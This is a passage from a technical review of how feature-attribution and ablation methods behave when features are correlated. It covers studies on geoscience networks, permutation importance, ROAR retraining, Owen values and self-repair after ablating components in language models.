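The real example uses data from 349 participants in a long-running Amsterdam health study. Adding weekly hours of physical activity to the model changes the coefficient linking high cholesterol to high blood pressure by only 3%, which does not count as confounding under the rule. The confounding estimated with the weighted model is 10%, and Schuster and colleagues conclude that noncollapsibility hid most of it.

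This example is much less convincing than the simulations. The exposure's effect and the noncollapsibility are both positive, which did not happen in the simulations and should not happen in a large sample with correct models. Physical activity barely predicted high blood pressure (its coefficient was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.01), so either effect should be small. Sampling noise or a poor model of who has high cholesterol could explain the difference. The weighted estimate looks more precise, with a standard error of 0.16 instead of 0.23, but weights of this kind can make the sample appear twice as large, which would be enough to produce that reduction.

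### Equally accurate networks with different attributions

Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can learn different functions. *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this affects attributions when features correlate.

Their features were simulated sea-surface temperatures on a grid with 460 ocean cells, drawn from a normal distribution with the correlations of real observations. To raise the correlations, they repeatedly mixed this correlation matrix with a matrix of all ones, which gave nine levels of correlation. The outcome was the sum of 460 piecewise linear functions, one per cell, so the correct attribution for a cell is the value of its own function. By this definition, the correct scores for the loan logit at (1, 1) are 1 for debt and 0.5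 for card use.

At each correlation level, Krell and colleagues trained ten networks on each of four training set sizes (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps), 360 networks in all. They then scored the cells with the gradient, input times gradient and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by hiding random combinations of cells without regard to their correlation. KernelSHAP needed 10,000 evaluations of the network per map, since with 5,000 the scores still changed from one run to the next. They compared pairs of attribution maps by computing their correlation across cells. They used the gradient only as a check, because it measures sensitivity and has almost no correlation with the true attribution in this kind of test.

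With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation between cells did not lower the scores' average agreement with the correct importance. Agreement rose at first, possibly because more uniform maps are easier to learn from. But it also varied more, with a sharp increase in spread at the sixth of the nine correlation levels, and there were more poor matches than at low correlation. Each level had its own randomly generated function, so part of a jump between two levels may come from the change of function. Input times gradient and KernelSHAP gave similar results. With a million training maps, both methods agreed closely with the correct importance at every level. Climate scientists rarely have that much data, since a century of monthly observations gives 1,200 maps.

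A match may be poor because the network learned a different function from the true one, so that even an accurate attribution differs from the truth. The correlation may also make the method misrepresent the network. Krell and colleagues tested for this second problem by comparing attributions with the network's behaviour. In one test they set 50 random cells to zero, repeated this 30 times, and recorded whether the output changed most when the cells had the highest total score. In another they changed one cell at a time. Neither measure of accuracy fell in general as the correlations rose, so they attribute the wider spread mainly to differences between the networks.

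They also scored square blocks of cells in two ways, by applying KernelSHAP to whole blocks and by adding up the scores of single cells. They argue that if correlation between neighbours had distorted the single-cell scores, the two results would differ, but they were nearly identical. (In FogNet, a real fog-forecasting network, the scores did depend heavily on the scale of the groups.)

Both checks have weaknesses. Setting cells to zero creates unrealistic maps, and an attribution can correctly describe the network's response to such maps while giving little information about its response to real ones. If a function is a sum of separate terms, a block's score equals the sum of its cells' scores at any correlation, so the near-identical results mainly show that the networks had learned something close to a sum. The effect of training data is better evidence, because the same methods closely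 matched the correct importance at the highest correlation once the networks had seen a million maps. This would be hard to explain if correlation itself made the methods fail.

Grouping cells into blocks made the attributions more consistent. Agreement with the correct importance rose substantially when Krell and colleagues went from single cells to 2 × 2 blocks, and the gain tended to be larger when the correlations were stronger. The networks had mostly differed in how they divided importance among neighbouring cells with almost the same temperature. Near-duplicates in the loan model behave the same way. Larger blocks show less detail, and a block of 8 × 8 cells already spans a quarter of the map's width.

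A Rashomon set is a set of models that predict about equally well but use the features differently. Krell and colleagues, citing Flora and colleagues, warn that an explanation that holds for only one model in the set can help debug that model but may mislead someone who wants to learn about the ocean. They suggest training several networks and comparing their attributions, because in their simulations, networks whose attributions agreed more with one another also agreed more with the correct attributions.

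Disagreement between networks is a useful warning sign, but agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose card use is an exact copy of debt and the true logit is 1.5x₁. Networks that start with small weights, or that train with weight decay, tend to divide the weight evenly between the two features. All of them could give each feature a score of about 0.75 at (1, 1), while the true attributions are 1.5 and 0.

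### Shuffling one of two correlated features

Differences between networks matter even more when a method evaluates them far from the data. Hooker and Mentch tested this by simulating an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. (Their paper was later published as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, with Zhou as a third author.) Features 1 to 5 have coefficients of 1, and features 6 to 10 have coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and only the first two are correlated. Hooker and Mentch repeatedly generated datasets of 2,000 cases and fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a network with 20 hidden units. They then shuffled each feature in turn and ranked the features by how much the error rose.

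When the first two features were independent, all three models ranked the features correctly. When their correlation was 0.9, the forest and the network ranked these two above the other features with the same coefficient of 1, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear regression still ranked the features correctly, because permutation importance in a linear model does not depend on the correlation and the sample was large enough to estimate the coefficients almost exactly.

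The forest and the network make mistakes because shuffling makes them extrapolate. If one of the two features is high and the other low, a tree predicts the average outcome of training cases near one end of the data or the other, which can be far from the original prediction. Networks extrapolate less predictably. When Hooker and Mentch plotted a network's average prediction against the first feature, the curves varied more between simulations if that feature was correlated.

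Errors of this kind usually raise the score. Suppose a shuffle should change the prediction by d, but the model makes an additional error e at the new point. The squared change is (d + e)². If e is unrelated to d and averages zero, this exceeds d² on average by the mean of e². Estimation error raises the lender's scores in the same way at ρ = 0.99 with 1,000 borrowers. The estimated coefficients are about 1 + u and 0.5 − u, where u has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the permutation importance averages 2.4 for debt and 0.9 for card use, instead of 2 and 0.5. A linear model therefore avoids this problem only when the data determine its coefficients well.

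In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of the two correlated features to 0.8, which should rank them below the features with a coefficient of 1. With few training cases, almost any correlation placed them above those features. Larger samples corrected the ranking when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, the two features' average rank, counted from the least important, moved closer to the correct value of 4 as the sample grew to 5,000, but it never fell below 5.

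*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* tests its restricted shuffling on the same ten features and argues that SHAP has the same extrapolation problem. Restricted shuffling avoids the unrealistic cases but changes what the score measures. The paper proves that, for a perfect model, the score becomes twice the variance that remains in the prediction when all the other features are known. In the ten-feature example, the two correlated features would then score about a fifth as much as the others with the same coefficient, and would rank below the feature with a coefficient of 0.5. This ranking is correct if importance means the information that only that feature provides, but not if it means the size of the coefficient.

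### Suppressors and watermarks

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested how attribution methods score suppressors in fitted logistic regressions. For each of five signal strengths, they generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. A class signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner was therefore useful only for removing the distraction from the upper left.

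Wilming and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class. They measured how often a method ranks an important pixel above an unimportant one, which is 50% for random scores. Permutation importance and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, both stayed at about 60% even when the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification. The pattern method came close to 100%. Permutation importance scored the upper right corner higher than the lower left, where there is a signal and no distraction. This may accurately describe the fitted model, since the model does use the upper right corner.

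*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to networks and nonlinear problems. It compared 16 methods on images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks against three kinds of background. In one problem, exclusive-or, the class depended on whether the two shapes had the same sign. In another, the shapes moved and rotated. In most cases, the methods scored worse on smooth backgrounds, in which neighbouring pixels correlate, than on random noise. The signal was also weaker against the smooth backgrounds in every problem except exclusive-or, so correlation may not explain all of the difference. PatternNet, which applies the pattern idea to networks, did well on the linear problem but generally lost its advantage on the nonlinear ones, except for exclusive-or.

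*XAI-TRIS* also compared a fully connected network with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. With moving shapes on a smooth background, the fully connected network classified 99.5% of images correctly and the convolutional network 100%. Their attributions nevertheless differed widely in quality, and a simple edge-detection filter that ignores the network did better than nearly all the attribution methods.

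In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) suggest that attribution methods may largely respond to whatever stands out in an image. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

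The networks in the first condition learned to use the watermark. Their accuracy, measured as the probability of ranking a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. If attributions reveal what a network has learned, the watermark should score much higher in these networks than in those from the second condition. Clark and colleagues compared the average score inside the watermarked area with the average over the whole image. Under all three training conditions, this ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one. Across five methods, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2% to 3%.

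Someone looking for shortcuts therefore could not use the size of these scores to tell whether a network relies on the watermark or has learned to discount it. This is partly because Clark and colleagues took absolute values. A network that uses the watermark as evidence for a dog may give it a score of the opposite sign from a network that subtracts it to get a clearer signal from the animal, and taking absolute values removes that difference.

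Their stronger conclusion, that the scores are largely independent of the model, is overstated. Watermarks received the highest scores in networks trained without them, and the difference between this condition and the second explained 10% to 33% of the variance, depending on the method. These networks' accuracy also fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared at random. The watermark did affect their output, so a high score was at least partly correct.

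Another experiment reversed the colour encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The images and the accuracy of the networks stayed essentially the same, but the watermark now lowered the ratio in all three conditions for two of the five methods, and in two conditions for integrated gradients. This is a known effect of the baseline. When the baseline is zero, bright pixels are far from it under the usual encoding and close to it under the reversed one.

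The watermark results come from one image task and one type of network. Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second study, which changed the lightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to the lightness channel in brighter images, whether or not lightness had been informative during training.

### The true function and the trained network

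The definition of correct importance varies among these studies, so a method can do well in one and badly in another. The table shows how their definitions treat two difficult cases: card use when its coefficient is zero, and a suppressor.

| Definition of correct importance | Studies | Card use if β₂ = 0 | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's coefficient or term in the true function | Schuster and colleagues, Krell and colleagues, Hooker and Mentch | Unimportant | Important |
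| An association between the feature and the outcome | Wilming and colleagues, *XAI-TRIS* | May be important | Unimportant |

Under either definition, the correct importance comes from the process that generated the data, but an attribution method has access only to the trained model. Suppose the true coefficients of debt and card use are 1 and 0.5, the features are near-duplicates, and a network has learned 0.5 and 1. For an input where both features equal 1, a method that reports scores of 0.5 and 1 describes the network correctly but fails the test, while one that reports 1 and 0.5 passes despite being wrong about the network. *XAI-TRIS* acknowledges a related problem: a network may need only some of the pixels that distinguish the classes, and an explanation that highlights only those is equally correct. One of its measures therefore counts only the credit given to pixels that do not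 distinguish the classes.

With a logistic regression, a researcher can resolve the ambiguity by checking the fitted coefficients. If they are 0.5 and 1, the fitted model differs from the truth and the method has reported that model correctly. A network has no such coefficients. Krell and colleagues tried to make the trained network match the true function by using up to a million training maps, but even networks with almost perfect predictions gave attributions that differed somewhat from the truth. Accurate predictions on realistic maps also don't show how a network responds when a method sets one cell to zero and leaves its neighbours unchanged. A researcher could instead set the network's weights by hand, so that its function is known everywhere. That would test the attribution method properly, but it would not show which functions networks learn from correlated data.

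## Real data: retraining without a feature and explaining features in groups

With real data, nobody knows the correct importance scores, but a researcher can still remove a feature, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy falls. This is the closest neural-network equivalent of dropping a predictor from a logistic regression, and correlation affects both in much the same way. Refitting the loan model without debt lowers its accuracy only from about 73% to 70%, because card use carries much of the same information. Refitting it without both debt and card use lowers its accuracy to chance.

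### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used retraining to test attribution methods on images. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) Their procedure, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

1. Train a network and use an attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
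2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

They applied it to three collections of photographs, Food 101, Birdsnap and ImageNet, the last of which has 1.28 million training images of many kinds of object. For each combination of method and share of pixels, they trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network.

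Random removal showed why retraining matters. The network classified 76.7% of the original ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A network trained on pictures altered this way reached 63.5%. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from missing information.

The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on ImageNet.

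| How the pixels were chosen | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 72.7% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Edge filter that ignores the network | 72.9% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 72.9% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4% | 41.6% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 69.2% | 39.2% | 10.4% |

On this test, gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random guessing on all three collections. The last two methods did far better, though Hooker and colleagues could not explain why. Both compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of an image, then one averages the squares and the other takes the variance.

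Hooker and colleagues had first checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the class. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. A fixed linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until removal reached the informative features. Hooker and colleagues took this as proof that tests without retraining mislead. But all 16 features shared a large common noise term, so the 12 were suppressors, which the fixed model used to cancel that noise. After retraining, the models could cancel the noise using only the four informative features. The fixed model's losses therefore correctly reflected its reliance on the 12 features, even though, as retraining correctly showed, the class could be predicted just as well without them.

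### What the retrained network recovers

If removing pixels does not lower accuracy, either the network did not use them or other pixels contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this ambiguity and hoped that any redundancy would show up as a sharp drop in accuracy once a larger share of pixels was removed. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

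How much a retrained network can recover therefore depends on the shape of the gaps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half the pixels from bird photographs in two ways, without using any information about a network. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. At 90% removal, the figures were 62% and 5%. The best attribution methods in ROAR also achieved about 5% on Birdsnap, another set of bird photographs.

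This partly answers a puzzle from Hooker and colleagues, who noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods remove pixels spread over the image. Song and colleagues tested the idea by smoothing attribution maps before running ROAR. Smoothing a map cannot add information about the network, yet one filter improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74, though some of the differences were small. The smoothness of the unprocessed maps alone accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy across methods. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside any ROAR score.

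A second problem is that ROAR removes different pixels from each image, whereas a lender who drops a predictor drops it for everyone. Suppose the lender deletes, for each borrower, whichever feature contributes more to the logit, and enters 0 in its place. If a borrower has a card use of 1 and a deleted debt figure, the debt must have been above 0.5. Such borrowers have an average debt of 1.1, compared with 0.8 for everyone with that card use, so the deletion itself gives a new model information about debt.

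Rong and colleagues describe the same effect in a task where the class is the side of the image on which an object appears. A good attribution method marks the object, ROAR deletes it, and the retrained network predicts the class from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the method scores poorly. To measure this effect in practice, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only the outlines of the removed regions, without any pixel values. Some reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

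Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the gap hard to detect. They ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with the mean colour as filler and 0.61 with the new filler. Some rankings also changed. Among four variants of integrated gradients, plain SmoothGrad, which had done badly in ROAR, came first and VarGrad last.

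The correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose from 0.15 to 0.84, so Rong and colleagues skip the retraining and save 99% of the computing time. Refitting without a feature is equivalent to averaging over it, which suggests why this works. A filler predicted from the neighbours roughly approximates that average, so the fixed network receives about the same information as a retrained one would extract. ROAD still favours smooth maps. The two filters of Song and colleagues improved its results in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons.

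### When recovery is the right answer

Whether the recovery is an error depends on what someone wants to know. A rejected applicant who asks whether the bank used his debt figure learns nothing from a model retrained without it. A lender who buys debt figures from a credit agency needs the retrained result, a fall from 73% to 70%, to decide whether they are worth the price. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) makes the same distinction in gamma-ray astronomy between what a trained model relies on and how much worse the analysis would be if a measurement were unavailable.

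Retraining without a feature and shuffling it in the trained network can give completely different results within one study. *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions* (2026) used a small network with 20 input features in six groups. Removing any one group and retraining did not make the predictions noticeably worse, and removing the four features on bid density slightly lowered the average error, from 0.0336 to 0.0328. But shuffling the average bid value in the trained network raised the squared error by 0.013, a large amount for predictions this accurate, so the network relied on a feature that it could have done without.

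Some researchers retrain a model to judge whether an explanation is faithful to it, which blurs the distinction between facts about the data and facts about the model. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) does this for models of students using tutoring software. It removes the highest-ranked features, retrains, and compares the loss with that from competing rankings. It also argues that the features are correlated because of how students behave, and that this is not a defect a better estimator should fix. That is a good reason to accept the result as a fact about the data. The result is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation could correctly name the feature a model uses most and still fail the test if that feature has a close substitute.

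Retraining also adds noise. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) added a feature that had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real ones. Its LOCO score should have been zero, but it varied widely and was often nonzero because two separately trained models never differ only in the missing feature. Permutation importance was zero because the fitted model did not use the feature. Hooker and Mentch found the opposite weakness, so neither method is safer in general.

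### Comparing the old network with the new one

After refitting a logistic regression, the lender can compare the two coefficients of card use, 0.5 and 1.23. The weights of a retrained network can't be compared this way because its hidden units have no fixed order. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged, so twenty hidden units can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion ways that all give the same function. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the predictions unchanged. A new random start may even produce different units altogether, so the weight from card use to the seventh unit of one network has no counterpart in another.

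The two networks can be compared by their accuracy, predictions and attributions, because these refer to inputs and outputs that both networks share. Accuracy is the crudest of the three. In the loan example, setting debt to zero without refitting the model gives the same accuracy as refitting it without debt, since both models predict default whenever card use is above average. But at a card use of 1, the first model gives a default probability of 0.62 and the second gives 0.77.

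High accuracy is also weak evidence that a network's attributions are correct. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions, and it explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. They derived the correct sensitivities and attributions from the equations and found that the network's own could be furthest from these where its forecasts were best.

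Attributions are the closest substitute for coefficients when a researcher compares models with and without a feature, provided the method, baseline and inputs stay the same. A change in attribution still means little unless it is larger than the change retraining alone would cause. Caraker and colleagues report that in 68% of 77 public data sets, retraining the same model with a different random seed could change the order of the SHAP scores. For a fair test, a researcher would therefore train several networks with the feature and several without it, then compare the difference between the two groups' average attributions with the spread within each group.

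Such tests are scarce. Studies that retrain a network without a feature tend to report only the loss of accuracy, not the scores of the remaining inputs. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) comes close. It replaced one input to a network that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments, which removed the strongest correlation, and then recomputed the SHAP scores. Correlations among the other inputs still distorted the scores.

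*Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features* (2025), a materials science paper, gives the clearest numbers. In the model with all 18 features, σ(m) had a SHAP importance of 0.67 and ranked third. In the model without the closely related feature σ(Z), its importance was 0.03 and it ranked fifteenth. The proxy effect can lower a score in this way if the two features pull the prediction in opposite directions, as with the logistic coefficients of 0.8 and −1. The study describes such counterbalancing and concludes that analysts must remove correlated features to get a true picture. That is right if the opposing terms only fitted noise. But if the difference between σ(m) and σ(Z) helps to predict the band gap, the high score was accurate and the low one describes a worse model.

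### A fog forecast explained at three scales

A researcher can treat correlated features as a unit instead of removing them one at a time. In *ModelLens* (2026), a system for choosing among AI models, a model's name and its description were each valuable inputs alone but added little to each other, so removing one at a time hid their importance. Researchers call retraining without the whole group leave-one-group-out, a term that the software package *xplainfi* (2026) uses alongside LOCO.

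In weather data, the way features are grouped can determine which ones appear important. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, studied FogNet, a network that predicts fog 24 hours ahead at an airport on the Texas coast. Its input is 384 maps, each with 32 × 32 cells, in five physical groups: wind; turbulence and humidity; temperature and humidity at different heights; conditions near the surface; and sea temperature. They shuffled small patches within single maps, then whole maps, then whole groups, and measured how much forecasting skill fell on 2,229 cases.

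The near-surface group was the most important of the five when Krell and colleagues added up the scores of patches or of single maps, but the least important when they shuffled each group as a whole. The group with temperatures at different heights scored close to zero patch by patch but mattered a good deal as a group. They say this is because fog tends to form when the air gets warmer with height, which cannot be seen from any single level. This can only be part of the explanation, because shuffling one level would also disturb the temperature profile. A score near zero suggests that the other levels, about a dozen, make up for the disturbed one.

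They interpret the differences between scales as indicating the size of the patterns FogNet has learned. But correlation alone can produce similar differences, as it does in the loan model, which contains no patterns.

| Score | Debt | Card use | Sum | Both as one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| LOCO | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 2.05 |
| Conditional Shapley value at (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

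Shuffling the two features together moves the logit further than the separate scores suggest, because high debt and heavy card use usually occur together and their effects add. In FogNet, neighbouring heights are strongly correlated, so we would expect a low sum of patch scores even if the network treated each height separately. Krell and colleagues advise computing scores at several scales and treating each as the answer to a different question, and this advice holds under either explanation.

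Krell and colleagues also retrained FogNet, leaving out one of the five groups each time. One training run takes more than two hours, so retraining without each of the 393,216 input values in turn would take about 90 years. The losses were similar whichever group was missing, which suggests that the groups can partly replace one another. This makes physical sense, since a layer of warm air above cold air also dampens turbulence and changes the wind near the ground. Grouping removes the competition between neighbouring heights but not between groups. They caution that, as with any refitting, these losses may be a poor guide to the original FogNet.

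### Owen values

Shapley values can also be adapted to groups of features. An Owen value averages only over the feature orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively, rather than over all orders, and the same rule can apply to groups within groups.

When the lender recorded card use twice, the conditional Shapley value of debt fell from 0.8 to 0.6. Grouping the two copies prevents this, because debt then comes either before both or after both. Its Owen value is ½ × 1.4 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.8, and each copy gets 0.35. This works only if the lender groups the right features. If debt is grouped with one copy and the other copy is on its own, debt gets 0.5 and the two copies together get 1.0.

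Owen values also need less computation than Shapley values. Suppose an analyst divides a map into halves and each half into two quarters. The Shapley value of one quarter requires comparisons with all eight combinations of the other three. The Owen value requires only four, because the opposite half is always either entirely present or entirely absent. Krell and colleagues used PartitionSHAP, a program that keeps halving the map down to single cells and uses most of its computation on regions with high scores. They modified it to separate the 384 maps first, which let them explain 293 forecasts in detail.

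PartitionSHAP halves an image by position, so its groups may not match the correlations in the data. For tabular data, it can instead build the groups by clustering the features, which would put the two copies of card use together.

A group score does not show how importance divides among the group's members. Krell and colleagues could see that the wind group mattered to FogNet, but not which heights or times the network used. A group can also score near zero while its members have large effects that cancel, as σ(m) and σ(Z) might if an analyst combined them. Not knowing the division matters little for near-duplicates, because the data hardly determine it, but it matters more for FogNet's wind maps, since a forecaster might want to know which maps to measure better.

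## Ablating components inside trained language models

Most researchers can't afford to retrain a large language model to see how much one part of it matters, so they usually ablate the part and leave the weights unchanged. This resembles setting debt to zero in the loan model without refitting it. But changing debt doesn't change card use, whereas overwriting one part of a network also changes the activations of later parts computed from it.

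### The residual stream

Each layer of a transformer computes something from the list of activations, or vector, at each position in the text and adds the result to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this step as

zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where zˡ is the vector after layer l, aˡ is the output of the layer's attention heads and mˡ is the output of its MLP. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons that, unlike the heads, works on one position at a time. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

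After the last layer, the model normalises the total by dividing it by a measure of its size, then multiplies the result by a matrix to get one number, also called a logit, for each possible next token. The difference between two of these logits is the logarithm of the odds of one token against the other, so it corresponds to the single logit of the loan model.

If the divisor stays fixed, each token's logit is a sum of contributions from all the heads and neurons, much as the loan logit is a sum of β₁x₁ and β₂x₂. These contributions depend on one another far more tightly than debt and card use do, because each activation is an exact function of the text and earlier activations. Treating each contribution as an importance score can therefore be misleading.

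### What to put in a component's place

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value can change the ranking of components. As with input features, the replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the component's average output (mean ablation), or its output on another text drawn at random (resample ablation). Li and Janson (2024) add a fourth option in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

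Three invented components show how the rankings can differ. The score is the average squared change in the logit.

| Component | Its activation | What it adds to the logit | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Close to 3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 | The activation | 9.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | Mean 0, with a standard deviation of 1 | The activation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
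| C | 1 or −1, equally often | The square of the activation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation ranks A first, although A adds nearly the same amount on every text and so carries almost no information about any particular text. Mean ablation ranks A last and scores B and C equally. Component C also adds the same amount to the logit on every text, but it never takes its mean value of 0, and the rest of the network responds differently to that value.

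A replacement can delete information about the text, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, so that later layers process the text as if it were a different one or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing. All four methods delete the same information, because none of the replacement values depends on the text. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing.

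They measured its size on indirect object identification, a standard test for language models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives a typical prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, gets about 80% of such prompts right. For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation.

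Optimal ablation has the lowest score by construction, so these percentages measure how much the methods disagree, not whether optimal ablation ranks components correctly. Li and Janson also compared each ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, and so changes little else. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

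Optimal ablation does not solve the problem of correlated features. It replaces an activation with a constant, which cannot vary with the other activations and so cannot use the information they carry about the missing one. If we measure squared changes in the logit, the best constant for debt in the loan model is its mean. Debt then scores 1 at any correlation, whereas its score after refitting (LOCO) is 0.36.

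### Direct and total effects

McGrath and colleagues distinguish two effects of a component. The direct effect is the change in the output when the component changes and all others keep their original activations. The total effect, which ordinary ablation measures, also includes the responses of later components. A researcher can calculate a head's direct effect without ablation by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix and keeping the layer normalization divisor fixed.

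Experiments on language models have often found that ablating a component changes the output less than its direct effect predicts, and researchers call the difference self-repair. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution and also an input to later components.

The first well-known case came from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who explained how GPT-2 Small identifies the indirect object of a sentence using a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name. Negative name movers, which normally lower the correct name's logit, lowered it less after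 the ablation. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random activations during training and so favors networks with redundant components.

McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They ablated one layer's attention output at a time by replacing it with outputs from 15 other prompts, then recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In their main example, layer 20's attention output contributed more after they ablated layer 18's. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Many late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less.

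For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs that lowered the logit less, and very little came from other attention layers taking over.

### Self-repair of single heads

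Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of one narrow task. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They measured this on a million tokens of text in Pythia-1B, an open research model, and then in other models. For each head, they concentrated on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it was usually incomplete.

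They gave no single figure for the share repaired, because it varied too much. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, they found no clear relation between the direct effect and the result of ablating the head. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

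Part of it comes from normalisation. Let S be the original divisor and S′ the divisor after the ablation. Then, for a head with no later components to influence,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 12, the head contributed 0.5, and the ablation slightly reduces the divisor, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27 instead of −0.5. Dividing the remaining contributions by a smaller number offsets nearly half of the expected drop.

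Correlation between components makes this likely. When several heads predict the same token, their outputs point in similar directions, so removing one noticeably shortens the summed vector. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

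Rushing and Nanda estimate normalisation's contribution at around 30%, but they describe this figure as a share of self-repair in one place and as a share of the head's direct effect in another. Their reported calculation gives a share of the direct effect, clipped to between 0 and 100% on each token. They present the figure as a rough indication.

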